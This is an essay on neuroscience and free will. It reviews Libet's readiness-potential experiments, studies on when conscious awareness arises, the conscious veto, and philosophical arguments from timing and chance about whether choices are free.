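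According to Closer to Truth's *Libet's Mind Time*, the patients' judgements of order matched the theory. The evidence was limited, though, because few patients could complete a full series of trials. Libet and colleagues also acknowledged that sensations from the cortex began less sharply than those from the skin. This could have made the cortical sensations seem late and given the theory some false support.

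Gomes (2002) argues that Libet was adding to his hypothesis to preserve it. In an earlier review, *Timing of Conscious Experience*, Gomes also objected to inferring how long a sensation takes to begin from how long the stimulus must last. The later pulses might make a sensation strong enough to notice or remember rather than start it. The half-second requirement also isn't fixed, since Libet's patients needed a train of pulses lasting only about 200 ms when the current was somewhat stronger. Half a second is therefore a poor estimate of how long awareness takes in general.

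Even if Libet was right about touch, his theory would create a problem for his work on intentions. If the brain dates a touch earlier than the moment it became conscious, it might do the same with an urge. A student who dated her urge to 200 ms before the movement might have become aware of it later, perhaps even after she moved. Comparing W times with the readiness potential makes sense only if W times show when awareness occurred, and the theory of backdating gives reason to doubt that they do.

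A later experiment by Libet's group gives the hypothesis more support. The researchers applied trains of stimulation lasting up to 750 ms to the thalamus, and patients guessed which of two intervals had contained the stimulus. According to Closer to Truth, the patients guessed better than chance even when the trains were too short for them to feel. The brain can therefore use information the person isn't aware of to answer correctly. This makes unconscious selection at least possible, although the experiment doesn't show that ordinary choices work that way.

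### A sound that sometimes becomes conscious

More recently, researchers have looked for the moment when the brain's responses to heard and unheard stimuli separate. In *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* (2021), Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues played vowels in continuous noise to 20 people while recording EEG. They used five loudness levels around the point where people can just hear a vowel, with 160 trials at each. In one session, participants identified each vowel and rated how audible it was.

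The researchers looked at how much the brain's response varied between trials. Suppose that a clearly heard vowel produces a response of 10 and an unheard one produces 0. If the response grows gradually with loudness, a borderline vowel should produce about 5 every time. If the response instead jumps between two states, the same vowel should produce 10 on half the trials and 0 on the other half. The average is 5 either way, but the jumping response has a standard deviation of 5, which falls to about 2.2 for a louder vowel that reaches the high state on 95% of trials. If the response jumps, it should therefore vary most near the threshold of hearing.

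For about the first 250 ms, the EEG fitted a gradual response. Between about 250 and 700 ms, it fitted two states, and the brain's state predicted fairly well whether the person would report hearing the vowel.

Reporting is yes-or-no, so the jump might have come from deciding what to report. In a second session, participants therefore heard the same sounds while doing unrelated tasks. The two states appeared again, but this time without the P300, a large brain wave that some theorists had taken as a sign of consciousness. Participants occasionally answered a question about what was on their minds, and 19% of the answers were "the sound". Brain activity from 250 to 700 ms after the sound predicted when they would give that answer.

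This is good evidence that the two-state response doesn't depend on having to report each sound, though the researchers still used occasional reports to connect the response with awareness. Dehaene says in his lecture that the all-or-none separation is only a first approximation, because an unseen stimulus can pass through nearly all the same stages as a seen one, more weakly and for less time. He also describes recordings from inside the brain in which activity in the thalamus separated at about 200 ms.

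These figures can't be applied directly to a choice, because the experiment measures time from the arrival of an external sound, and there is no such starting signal when a person picks a city. If a completed selection had to go through the same process as a faint vowel, awareness might follow it by a quarter of a second or more. But the activity that makes a person aware of Osaka might also complete the selection, in which case there would be no delay.

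### Looking for ignition when a picture disappears

A large experiment gives reason to doubt that experimenters can use ignitions to time awareness of a choice. That method would work if every change in what a person is aware of came with an ignition. Before the experiment, supporters of global workspace theory and integrated information theory agreed on what each theory predicted, and neutral teams then collected and analysed the data. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as a unified whole, and its supporters expect that network to be mainly at the back of the cortex.

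Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, showed faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes to 256 people for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They used functional MRI with 120 people, magnetoencephalography (which measures the brain's magnetic fields) with 102, and electrodes inside the brain with 34 epilepsy patients. Participants looked for particular targets, and the main timing analyses used pictures irrelevant to the current task.

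Workspace theory predicted a brief ignition in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, 0.3–0.5 seconds after a picture appeared and another after it vanished. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed both predicted responses. A less restrictive search found one electrode that responded to both events, but it did so 0.15 seconds after each, earlier than predicted. Ten electrodes in visual areas did show the predicted pattern, so the analysis could detect it.

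Activity in the prefrontal cortex also reflected only some of what people saw. From electrodes there, researchers could tell whether a picture was a face or an object, but not which way a face was turned, which people could plainly see. The results conflicted with integrated information theory too. It predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as a picture was visible, but the researchers found only brief synchrony.

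The most important result for timing is that no prefrontal ignition was detected when the picture disappeared, although people presumably noticed that it had gone. A defender of workspace theory could reply that the disappearance was irrelevant to the task and got little attention. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that supporters of the theory have published their own reading of the data. The experiment doesn't refute the idea that awareness of a choice comes with an ignition, because nobody was choosing between actions and every picture was clearly visible. But if ignition can be missing when awareness changes, its absence in a choice experiment would not show that the person was still unaware of the choice.

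### Knowing that one has decided

Kang, Petzschner and colleagues (2017), in *Piercing of Consciousness as a Threshold-Crossing Operation*, studied decisions directly. Five people watched a cloud of dots in which some drifted left or right while the rest moved at random. The dots stayed on the screen for 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. After a delay, participants heard a tone and indicated the direction with a stylus. They then set a clock hand to the moment they felt they had made up their minds. Unlike Libet's students, they could not have confused the decision with a movement, because they moved only later.

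The researchers needed a way to check the reported times. They used the fact that in an accumulator model the same quantities determine how quickly a person decides and how often she is right. A high threshold, for example, makes her slower but more accurate. If the reported times really mark the threshold crossing, they should predict her accuracy, even though she was never trying to report it. The model gives the probability of answering "right" as

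*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*B*κ(*C* − *C*₀)))

where *C* is the strength of the motion to the right, *B* is the height of the threshold, κ is how much the motion contributes to the evidence, and *C*₀ is the person's bias. For one participant, the reported times alone gave *B* = 0.62, κ = 40.4 and *C*₀ = 0.007. With 3.2% of the motion to the right, the model therefore predicts that she will answer "right" 78% of the time, and with 6.4%, 95% of the time.

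Such predictions matched the choices of four of the five participants well. The fifth participant's clock reports did not predict his choices, although he seems to have judged the dots the same way as the others.

Perhaps people set the clock later when a trial felt harder, without remembering any moment of decision. When Kang and colleagues replaced the reported times with other patterns that also rose with difficulty, even modest changes spoiled the predictions. In trials with a 0.8-second display where the decision seemed to have ended near the middle, dots shown before that point also influenced the answer more than dots shown after it. A feeling of difficulty that arose afterwards would not explain why people had stopped using the dots.

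This is strong evidence that awareness of having decided depends on completing the decision, but weaker evidence that the two happen at the same moment. The model adds a constant delay to each person's decision time, and for the four participants these constants were 131, 227, 562 and 790 ms. Recordings from monkeys suggest that about 200 ms of this passes before the dots start to affect the accumulator. Subtracting that puts the clock reports between 69 ms before the crossing and 590 ms after it. A person can't be aware of having finished before she finishes, so some of this must be error in reading or remembering the clock, or in the 200 ms estimate. But the constant could also include a real delay in awareness. Kang and colleagues think there is little room for such a delay, which seems too confident for two of their participants.

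The experiment also doesn't rule out awareness before the selection. Han and colleagues describe the accumulation of evidence in this task as unconscious, but Kang and colleagues say their participants may have been conscious of some or all of it. For example, someone watching the dots could think "probably left" for a while before deciding.

The same is true of Libet's task. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* points out that people who report when they decided probably give the time of their final decision, not the time when they started to consider it. We would therefore expect a late report from someone who had been consciously considering a movement for several seconds, because the report shows only when she finished deciding.

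### Events that change an earlier experience

Sometimes what a person experiences at one moment seems to depend on what happens afterwards. Dennett and Kinsbourne, a philosopher and a neurologist, discuss several examples:

- In *colour phi*, a red spot flashes, and 200 ms later a green spot flashes a short distance away. People see one spot that moves across and turns green halfway. The brain can't have added the change of colour until the green spot arrived.
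- In the *cutaneous rabbit*, a device gives five taps at the wrist, two near the elbow and three on the upper arm. People feel a series of evenly spaced hops up the arm, starting with the second tap. If the later taps never come, they feel all five at the wrist.
- In *metacontrast*, a second flash makes people deny having seen the first, although they can guess better than chance whether there were two.

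*Timing and awareness of movement decisions* notes that later events can also shift the reported time of an intention. One example is a magnetic pulse over the supplementary motor area just after the movement.

Colour phi has two natural explanations. The brain might hold the red spot back until the green one arrives, then edit the sequence before the person experiences it. Dennett and Kinsbourne call this "Stalinesque", after show trials that present a false story from the start. Or the person might briefly experience two separate spots, and then the brain rewrites her memory. They call this "Orwellian", after the falsified archives in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

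A reaction-time test doesn't settle the matter. People told to press a button when they see red would press it about equally fast whether or not a green spot followed, which suggests that they were aware of the red spot before the green one appeared. But a defender of the Stalinesque version can say that the brain started the press unconsciously. Either side can explain whatever the person does or says, and she can't tell from her own memory which is right.

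Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that there is no fact for the two sides to disagree about. In their Multiple Drafts model, different parts of the brain register different things at different times and keep revising them, and the results don't have to arrive at any one place to become conscious. Each event in the brain has a definite time, but none marks the exact onset of awareness. Some philosophers disagree and think that a fuller account of metacontrast favours the Stalinesque version.

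A similar question arises about the woman and her cities. She may never have been conscious of Lisbon, or she may have been conscious of it for a tenth of a second and forgotten it as soon as Osaka was selected. If Dennett and Kinsbourne are right, there may be no answer. Even if there is one, asking her afterwards won't reveal it.

How much this weakens the order claim depends on the length of the gap. Dennett and Kinsbourne think the ordinary distinction between "not yet observed" and "already observed" breaks down over periods of up to several hundred milliseconds. The 350 ms between the readiness potential and W falls within that range. If a selection were completed ten seconds before awareness, the gap would fall outside the range, and it would make sense to say that the person found out late.

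### Experience before report

The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes conscious access from felt experience. If he is right, the woman might have some experience of leaning towards Osaka before she could report it, so we can't infer that her experience of the choice began when she could first report it.

The size of this possible gap depends on the theory. According to Dehaene's lecture, researchers disagree about whether consciousness of a stimulus comes with local loops of activity in sensory areas at 100–200 ms or with sustained activity across the brain at 300–600 ms. On the first view, a person could see something at least a tenth of a second before it becomes available for report, which on the second view happens at the later stage.

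Experience might also grow gradually even if the ability to report it arrives suddenly. In *Multisensory perceptual awareness*, Noel, Faivre and colleagues (2019) gave 29 people faint flashes and sounds as cues, followed by a touch that they had to locate as quickly as possible. Each person did this for ten hours. When a flash and a sound came together but a person noticed only one, their reaction time fell between those for noticing both and noticing neither. Noel and colleagues take this as evidence for intermediate degrees of experience. The measure is indirect, because a partly noticed cue may also have had a weaker effect on unconscious processes. But if awareness of a choice does grow gradually, any single starting time will depend partly on how much awareness the experimenter decides to count.

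### How to tell the orders apart

An experiment on the three orders would need to measure when the selection ends, without asking the person, and when she can report it, without relying on her memory. The analysis of the dots suggests how to do the first, since a selection is over when new information can no longer influence it.

Suppose people choose between a pink balloon and a blue one that they like equally. On some trials, one balloon briefly brightens at a random time, which makes people slightly more likely to pick it. The experimenter finds the last moment at which brightening a balloon still affects the choice. On other trials, a tone sounds instead, and people say whether they have settled on a colour and, if so, which. The experimenter also allows for the time people take to see the change and to respond to the tone, measuring each delay separately on trials where a signal tells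 them which colour to take.

If, after these corrections, brightening a balloon stops affecting the choice 500 ms before the keypress but people can't name the colour they chose until 200 ms before it, awareness comes after the selection. If both happen at 500 ms, awareness comes at the selection, or too close to it for the experiment to separate them. As in the experiment by Gavenas and colleagues, people would have to stop at the tone, so that movements already under way were not mistaken for awareness.

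This would not test whether awareness comes before selection, because everyone can see both balloons and is aware of them. A test of that would need people to come up with the options themselves. The experimenter could ask people to name a city, interrupt them at a random moment and ask for every city they have in mind. If they often name two or three and say they haven't decided yet, they are aware of candidates before selecting one. The interruption might itself bring cities to mind, but then people should name about as many after half a second as after two seconds. If they name more the longer they have been thinking, they probably had at least some of those cities in mind before the interruption.

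## Whether a free choice must be made consciously

Suppose an experiment like that one showed that the woman could not name Osaka until after her brain had selected it. Many people would conclude that she had not chosen it freely. Their reasoning, the argument from order, is short:

1. A choice is free only if the person consciously makes it.
2. The selection is complete before the person is aware of it.
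3. So the choice is not free.

Whether the conclusion follows depends on what it means to make a choice consciously. The psychologist Max Velmans, in *Preconscious Free Will*, distinguishes three senses in which a mental process can be conscious. The person may be conscious of the process itself, as she partly is when she works through a problem in her head. The process may produce a conscious experience, as when a reader is aware of the words on a page but not of how she recognises them. Or consciousness may affect how the process turns out.

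If premise 1 only required a choice to produce a conscious experience, a choice could be free even if awareness came late. The argument therefore works only with the third meaning, because awareness that arrives after a selection can't have affected it. But the person may have been aware of the options, and of the reasons for each, long before the selection. Someone who has weighed a job offer for a week could become aware of her final answer a fraction of a second after it was selected, and her conscious thinking could still have led to that answer. Premise 2 counts against her freedom only if nothing relevant was conscious before the selection.

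### Reasons to require consciousness

Libet accepted the first premise. He thought that a person who merely becomes aware of a choice that began unconsciously does not control what she does and should not be held responsible for it. He compared such a choice to what people do during some epileptic seizures, or to the obscenities that some people with Tourette's syndrome shout. Nobody regards these as free acts, so he asked why an unconscious act by a healthy person should count as one.

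The comparison also overlooks that the woman's answer could begin unconsciously and still depend on what she had heard and what she wanted. If the questioner had asked for an African city, she would have said "Nairobi". A seizure, by contrast, doesn't respond to reasons, and someone with Tourette's may shout despite wanting to stay quiet.

The psychologist Daniel Wegner (2004) argues in *Précis of The illusion of conscious will* that the feeling of choosing is an inference. A person feels that she willed an action when a thought about it came to mind just beforehand, the thought matched the action, and nothing else seemed to have caused it. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Mind's Self-Portrait* describes an experiment in which a participant and an accomplice of the experimenter moved a cursor together. On some trials, the accomplice forced the cursor to stop on an object that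 the participant had heard named. Participants who heard the name 30 seconds before the stop did not feel that they had intended it. Those who heard it one or five seconds before were more likely to feel that they had, although the accomplice caused all of these stops.

So people can feel that they willed something they did not do, and the feeling of choosing does not prove that they chose. The feeling may still be accurate most of the time. People on a stationary train sometimes think it is moving, but they usually perceive motion correctly, and everyday actions seldom involve an accomplice. Wegner, in *The mind's best trick*, says only that experiences of will "might not reflect direct perceptions" of a thought causing an action. According to Velmans (2004), in *Why Conscious Free Will Both Is and Isn't an Illusion*, Wegner also accepts that the feeling affects later thinking. For instance,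 a woman who believes that she chose Osaka might defend the choice or avoid repeating it.

The philosopher Neil Levy defends a requirement that is easier to meet. *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (Caruso, 2015) explains his view that people are responsible for an action only if they are conscious of some of the facts that, as they understand them, make it right or wrong. If a host hands a guest a plate of food containing peanuts, Levy would ask whether the host was aware that the guest is allergic to them. It would not matter whether the host became aware of choosing that plate before or after his hand began to move.

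For Levy, a person is aware of a fact when she can easily recall it in response to ordinary cues and it is already affecting what she thinks or does. A host who would remember the allergy only if someone asked him about it directly is not aware of it in this sense. Levy relies on global workspace theory, according to which a person can check her plan against everything else she believes and values once a fact is conscious. On this view, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, people who are unaware of the relevant facts don't sufficiently control the moral significance of what they do, and their actions don't express who they are as moral agents.

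Levy concludes that Libet and Wegner were investigating the wrong requirement. He thinks people want conscious deliberation to make a difference to their actions, which it can do without starting the movement. Caruso (2018), in *Consciousness, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, likewise separates views that require conscious initiation from views that require awareness of an action's important features. Only views of the first kind support the argument from order. Levy's requirement barely applies to naming a city, because no moral fact favours Osaka over Lisbon. He also thinks that meeting it is not enough for responsibility, because luck prevents anyone from being responsible for anything.

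### Choices a person makes before she knows it

Velmans rejects premise 1. He accepts from Libet's results that the brain selects a response before the person experiences a wish to act, but he denies that this takes the choice away from her. He argues that she is more than her conscious experience, and that the processes that compared her options in light of her needs, goals and the likely consequences were also hers. He calls this "preconscious free will". He imagines a defendant who pleads that his brain determined his crime before he was conscious of deciding. The judge accepts that the conscious decision is not guilty but says the court will still have to jail his brain.

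Libet replied that this is not genuine free will, because Velmans assumes that the processes are deterministic. Velmans is a compatibilist and Libet wanted choices that natural laws do not determine, so they would still disagree even if awareness always came first.

Velmans is less convincing when he uses the feeling of freedom as evidence. He argues that conscious experience is generally accurate, so an act that feels voluntary usually is. He allows for exceptions, such as a person who feels free to move a phantom limb. But in Wegner's experiment, a well-timed word made people feel responsible for someone else's act. We need another way to tell whether an unconscious process was flexible and responsive to the person's goals, such as changing the situation and seeing whether her behaviour adapts.

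Several philosophers reach a similar position by thinking about blame. Nomy Arpaly, Angela Smith and George Sher, whom Caruso lists as opponents of Levy's thesis, point to everyday cases in which people seem responsible although they are unaware of their reasons. For example, if I forget a close friend's birthday, my friend may be hurt even though I didn't decide to forget, because forgetting seems to show how little the friendship matters to me. On this view, a choice is mine if it expresses what I value, even if I don't know it does.

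### A swerve, a sleepwalker and a word

Libet says that a quick reaction to an unexpected stimulus has no readiness potential before it and is not a freely voluntary act. This implies that the driver who yanked the wheel to avoid a pedestrian before she was aware of doing it deserves no more credit than someone whose arm twitched. That is an awkward consequence, because most people would probably thank her.

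A view based on values can explain the thanks if the swerve reflects her concern for other people. Whether it does depends on how flexible her response is. Levy describes well-practised sequences as "action scripts", in which each movement triggers the next, as when an experienced driver changes gear. Scripts run efficiently without consciousness but adapt poorly. If the driver would have swerved the same way into a crowded bus stop, the swerve is evidence of her reflexes but not much evidence of her concern. If she would have braked instead, some process was taking account of what mattered before she was aware of it.

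Mirabella (2012), in *Volitional Inhibition and Brain–Machine Interfaces*, gives the example of a person who stops mid-step because a car has suddenly appeared. Mirabella calls this inhibition "volitional" but adds that the word does not imply conscious participation.

Sleepwalking counts against the idea that every complicated, apparently purposeful act is the person's own. On 24 May 1987 Kenneth Parks got up from his couch, drove 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's home, strangled his father-in-law until he passed out and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. Parks pleaded that he had been sleepwalking. He and other members of his family had a history of sleepwalking, and recordings showed that his sleep was abnormal. The court found him not guilty, and Canada's Supreme Court upheld the verdict. Caruso also describes a woman who, after taking a sleeping pill, sent three emails in six minutes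 inviting friends to dinner and later remembered none of it.

Velmans says that "I" includes my unconscious mind, so he needs to explain why the killing was not Parks's own act. He could answer that Parks made no informed choice in the light of his goals and the likely consequences. The view based on values has more trouble. Suppose Parks had secretly hated his parents-in-law. The attack would then have matched how he felt, yet it still seems wrong to blame him as if he had been awake, because he could not weigh the hatred against his other values or against the fact that he was killing someone. Levy's account handles this case well because it implies that a person needs consciousness to consider an act in light of everything else she cares about, even if she doesn't need it to start one.

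Speech is the most ordinary of the three cases and perhaps the most damaging to premise 1, because almost nobody would speak freely if a free choice had to be a conscious selection. When someone pauses in mid-sentence, she may feel an effort to find the right word, but Velmans points out that she is not aware of how she searches her memory or judges which word fits. He says that, in a sense, people find out what they wanted to say by saying it.

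The philosopher and psychologist William James thought that more was conscious in these pauses. A person trying to remember a name has a gap in her mind with a definite shape, and wrong names don't fit it. The psychologist Bruce Mangan suggests that such feelings of fit or misfit let consciousness guide the search by setting a target and signalling whether each word meets it. Velmans replies that unconscious processes also produce the feeling of a good fit, so the judgement has already been made by the time the feeling arises. He may be right about how the feeling arises, but it can still matter that the person is aware of the general point she wants to make. Someone who knows that her remark will humiliate a colleague is to blame for it even if she did not consciously pick a single word.

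In all three cases, the timing of the selection is a poor guide to whether the act was the person's own. Her ability to respond to the facts and to her own values is a better guide, though awareness often seems to give her that ability.

### Urges, intentions and decisions

The second premise is that a selection is complete before awareness. Libet's evidence depends on treating the start of the readiness potential as a decision, but the philosopher Alfred Mele has objected that it could be something else. An urge inclines a person to act, an intention is a settled plan to act now or later, and a decision is the event of settling on that plan. Someone can have an urge to scream at an irritating colleague and decide not to. An article in New Humanist notes that Libet variously described what his subjects were timing as urges, wishes, wants, intentions and decisions.

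The article supports the distinction with two of Libet's other experiments. In one, he told people to flex at a prearranged clock time. In the other, he told them to prepare to flex at that time but to veto the movement 100–200 ms beforehand. The averaged EEG ramps looked much the same until the second died away, about 150–250 ms before the set time. People in the second experiment knew from the start that they would not flex, so they could not have decided to flex, and their ramp was not such a decision. If the two ramps had the same source, the ramp in the first experiment was not a decision to flex either. The ramp before a spontaneous movement might also be an urge or a state of preparation, with the decision coming later and perhaps consciously.

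This is a good argument against assuming that the ramp is a decision. It is weaker evidence of what the ramp is, because different processes can produce similar averages, and a prearranged movement may not begin the way a spontaneous one does. Wittmann, Montemayor and Dorato (2025), in *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain*, add that in about a third of individual trials the voltage becomes more positive before a movement. If so, the negative drift can't be a decision that comes before every movement.

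Another reply is that the important decision came much earlier. Wittmann and colleagues point out that Libet's subjects decided to take part at the start and then repeated an almost automatic task dozens of times. Cheron and Cebolla (2026) likewise say in *The performance of mind* that the subjects had consciously decided to move, and that only their awareness of the exact moment came late.

This reply works for the flick of a wrist because the person had agreed to flick it and had no reason to care when. It works less well for choosing between options. A woman who agrees to name a city has consciously chosen to answer, but not to say Osaka rather than Lisbon. Similarly, someone who agrees to let a coin decide where to have lunch chooses to use the coin but not the restaurant. The reply works even less well for the job abroad, because the woman has agreed to give an answer but still has to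 decide whether to go.

### A second selection

Libet defended free will by proposing that people can consciously veto an action before it happens. By his corrected figure, people become aware of an urge about 150 ms before the muscle becomes active. He thought that nothing could stop the movement in the last 50 ms, which leaves about 100 ms for a veto. He thought it unlikely that consciousness was also needed to trigger the movement, since people complete automatic acts without any reportable wish to do so.

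Libet later extended his idea of a conscious veto to include selection among possible actions. Information Philosopher's *The Neuroscience of Free Will* quotes his 2004 book *Mind Time*, which describes unconscious initiatives "burbling up" in the brain and the conscious will selecting which of them may go forward. He had written almost the same sentence in 1999. On this view, candidate actions form unconsciously, but the final selection is conscious. The website treats this as a two-stage model of free will and suggests that the readiness potential might be the brain considering its options.

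The woman naming a city could stop "Osaka" when it came up first, stop "Nairobi" if that came up next, and then let "Lisbon" through. A series of vetoes can therefore function as a choice among several options. But Libet had no evidence for such a series, because his subjects had only one movement to make. It is also unclear when letting an initiative through counts as a decision. A guard who checks each visitor and waves one in has decided to admit that visitor, but a guard who has fallen asleep lets visitors in without deciding anything. The woman selected Lisbon only if she was ready to stop it had she seen a reason to, and 100 ms leaves very little time to see one.

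If the veto were the only conscious contribution, freedom would consist entirely of not doing things. Libet found this fitting, since most of the Ten Commandments are prohibitions. He also thought people should feel guilty only about acting on their urges, since they can't prevent the urges themselves. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* objects that doing the right thing sometimes requires acting, not just suppressing an impulse. A person may strongly want not to jump into cold water but decide to do it because a child is drowning. Velmans accounts for such cases by noting that someone can overrule a wish *not* to act as well as a wish to act.

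### A duel with a computer

Libet's EEG equipment could not record spontaneous vetoes. In 2016, Schultze-Kraft and colleagues found a way to detect a movement while a person was still preparing it. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* describes their experiment as a duel. Ten people each won a point by pressing a floor button with a foot while a light was green and lost one by pressing after it turned red. In the first stage the light turned red at random times. The researchers used the EEG from that stage to train a program to detect upcoming movements, and in the two later stages the program turned the light red whenever it detected one.

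At first, participants beat the light on about two-thirds of trials, but against the trained program they beat it on only about a third. On roughly 20% of trials, they pressed the button after the light had turned red. On another 15%, their calf muscle became active but they stopped before pressing. On the rest, the light turned red and they showed no sign of moving.

When the light turned red more than about 200 ms before the muscle would have become active, people almost never moved. The program might have raised false alarms on those trials, so the researchers checked in two ways. First, on 40% of the trials in the later stages, the program recorded its prediction but left the light green. Many of these silent predictions came more than 200 ms before a real movement, whereas people almost never moved after such early predictions when the light turned red. Second, the researchers looked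 at a brain rhythm that changes during motor preparation and has a different source from the readiness potential. On trials without movement in the later stages, this rhythm had already changed when the light turned red, but it had not changed when the light turned red at random. People therefore probably did cancel a movement on at least some of these trials.

The readiness potential began more than a second before movement, so its start does not commit a person to moving. This rules out an irreversible early decision, but not one that people can still overturn. A red light might also have kept some people from deciding to move. *Free Will and Neuroscience* notes that the program predicted when and whether people would move, but not which action they would perform, so the duel provides no evidence about selection among several candidates.

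Libet's veto may still be possible even if people can't prevent a movement from starting in the last 200 ms before it and first notice the urge to move 150 ms before it. The 200 ms includes the time a person needs to see and recognise the red light before she can begin to stop, which someone who changes her own mind doesn't need. If seeing and responding to the light takes 150 ms, the brain could cancel the movement until about 50 ms before the muscle becomes active, which is Libet's figure. People also stopped after their calf muscle had become active in 15% of trials, so a movement can begin and still not achieve its purpose.

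A more serious limitation of the experiment is that a light told participants when to stop, whereas Libet claimed that people can veto an urge of their own accord. Schultze-Kraft and colleagues showed that late stopping is possible, but not that conscious will starts it. In a later experiment, *Suppress Me if You Can*, participants learned after each movement how large their readiness potential had been and tried to make the next one smaller, but there was no evidence that they could. People seem better able to control whether they move than to control the build-up that usually comes first.

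### Brain activity before a decision to hold back

Velmans asked why the veto should be exempt from the timing that Libet found for wishes. A wish takes about 350 ms of brain activity to become conscious. A decision to veto it must consider possible consequences, so it should be at least as complicated as the wish, but it would have only 150 ms to develop. Libet's own theory of touch requires an even longer period, about half a second of brain activity, before any awareness.

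Velmans also cited studies of children and adults who had to lift one finger while keeping the others still, and of marksmen steadying a rifle. Slow *positive* voltage shifts appeared when these people tried to hold still, so stopping might have its own unconscious preparation. Libet answered that nobody in those studies was vetoing an urge, and Velmans agreed.

*There Is No Free Won't* (Filevich, Kühn and Haggard, 2013) came closer to testing a veto. After a warning, a coloured circle signalled whether participants should press a key at once, press it after the shortest possible delay, not press it at all, or choose between pressing at once and delaying. Instructions to press at once were the most common, and fast responses to them earned money, so participants had good reason to prepare a press on every trial. Delaying would then mean briefly holding back a prepared movement. The analysis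 of brain activity covered 13 people.

Just before the circle appeared, the EEG was more negative on trials where people went on to choose a quick press than on trials where they chose to delay. There was no such difference when the circle signalled which to do. Free choices also took about 90 ms longer than instructed ones, which suggests that people were still deciding after the circle appeared. Filevich and colleagues conclude that unconscious activity influences decisions to hold back, and that these decisions may be no more free than decisions to act.

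The evidence is fairly thin. Filevich and colleagues divided the 150 ms before the circle into three parts. When they compared free quick presses directly with free delayed ones, the difference was statistically reliable only in the middle part (p = 0.024, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). They also counted the slower half of each person's free choices as decisions to delay, although people can be slow for other reasons. The free response times did not fall into two groups as clearly as the instructed ones, so some of the slower responses may not have been decisions to delay. Lapses of attention could also have affected which half some trials fell into, although the researchers reasonably argue that ordinary lapses are too small to explain the gap of about 600 ms between quick and delayed presses.

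A short delay is also only a mild veto, since the person still presses the key. The researchers assumed that the earlier activity was unconscious without asking the participants. Even if all of this held up, the activity would have made holding back more or less likely, but would not have determined the choice before the person was aware of deciding.

### Where a veto comes from

Libet anticipated evidence of this kind. He allowed that a person may need earlier brain activity to become aware of a veto, and that unconscious processes may supply the considerations behind it. But he said these processes need not determine whether she accepts or rejects the urge. His reply is hard to make sense of if awareness of the veto begins to build up before the veto exists. It also leaves the source of the veto unexplained. If nothing beforehand determines whether she stops, the veto may be as much a matter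 of luck as a random selection would be.

There is a more general reason not to require that a veto have no unconscious origins. If a veto is free only when a free conscious decision started it, then another free conscious decision must have started that one, and so on. If each decision took a tenth of a second, a chain of a hundred would last ten seconds, and no conscious decision would have started the first. No veto could meet this requirement, because nobody can choose every thought before having it.

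Every view of free will faces this regress, whether it assumes determinism or indeterminism. Libet proposed that consciousness might be a non-physical field that arises from the brain and acts back on it, but a decision in such a field would still have to follow from an earlier conscious decision, follow from something else, or come from nothing. An unconscious origin therefore can't make a veto unfree, unless no being could ever act freely.

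Timing still matters, because a decision can begin unconsciously and still be incomplete when the person becomes aware of it. Suppose the woman is about to say "Osaka" when she remembers that her questioner was robbed there. She did not choose to remember this. If the memory becomes conscious and then leads her to stop, her awareness of it contributes to the veto. If the memory comes to mind only after her brain has cancelled the word, her awareness plays no part in the veto. The argument from order depends on the second sequence, but the evidence that Filevich and colleagues found is consistent with both.

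Velmans would say that even in the first story, the brain processes behind the memory had the causal effect, and the experience of remembering merely accompanied them. This objection applies to any claim that felt experience has effects, but not to claims about conscious access, which is roughly what Levy thinks responsibility requires.

Conscious thought can also shape a veto long before it happens. Wittmann and colleagues adopt the Stoic idea that people build up freedom over time, and to different degrees, by practising control over their first reactions. A man who learns that he keeps interrupting his colleagues might resolve to stop and spend months catching himself. Eventually he may stop mid-word before he notices the urge to speak. That veto would be complete before he was aware of it, but he would not have made it without the earlier resolution.

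## Whether chance in the selection removes control

A man who has trained himself not to interrupt can take credit for a veto that he didn't consciously start, because it came from his own resolution. He could hardly take credit if a random event among his neurons had happened to stop him. The argument from chance applies this thought to choices in general:

1. A choice is free only if the person controls which option she takes.
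2. Chance settles which option she takes.
3. A person does not control what chance settles.
4. So the choice is not free.

The timing of awareness does not affect whether chance removes control. A woman could have both options clearly in mind and still lack control if a random event determined which one she took.

The word "chance" has to mean the same thing in premises 2 and 3. In *On Freedom's Mystery*, the philosopher René van Woudenberg (2020) tests a similar argument by Peter van Inwagen using four meanings of the word: an outcome might be unpredictable, lack determining causes, lie outside the agent's control or be unintended by any agent. If "chance" means that an outcome lacks determining causes, brain research might one day support premise 2, but premise 3 would need a defence, because people may be able to control outcomes that earlier events don't make certain. If it means that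 the outcome lies outside the agent's control, premise 3 is true by definition, but premise 2 assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

Van Woudenberg concludes that the argument fails on all four meanings. This leaves open what could give the agent control over an outcome that nothing determines, and a thought experiment by van Inwagen makes that question hard to answer.

### The same moment a thousand times

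Van Inwagen thinks that free will requires more than one possible future. In *Metaphysics* (2009), he gives the example of Jane, who is deciding whether to confess everything or go on deceiving someone. In his view, she has free will here only if she is able to do either. In a passage quoted in peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012), he imagines God returning the universe a thousand times to exactly the state it was in before such a choice, while we watch every replay.

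Suppose a woman in a café likes tea and coffee equally, and nothing determines which she will order. If the moment were replayed 1,000 times, she would order tea about 500 times and coffee the rest. Her thoughts, character and thirst are the same in every replay, so no one could predict her order with better than even odds. Her actual order came from the same process, so if she ordered tea, it is hard to see how she, rather than luck, determined that.

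(William James had imagined a smaller rewind in an 1884 lecture. He walks home along Divinity Avenue, ten minutes of the universe vanish, and from exactly the same starting point he takes Oxford Street. James wasn't alarmed by this, since either route would look perfectly reasonable afterwards.)

Now suppose that coffee keeps her awake at night, so she orders tea in about 990 of 1,000 replays and coffee in about ten. Her reasons now affect how often she orders each drink. If she were about to start a night shift, she might order coffee 990 times instead. Her wish to sleep explains each of the 990 teas fairly well, but it doesn't explain the ten coffees, because she had the same wish and the same thoughts when she ordered them.

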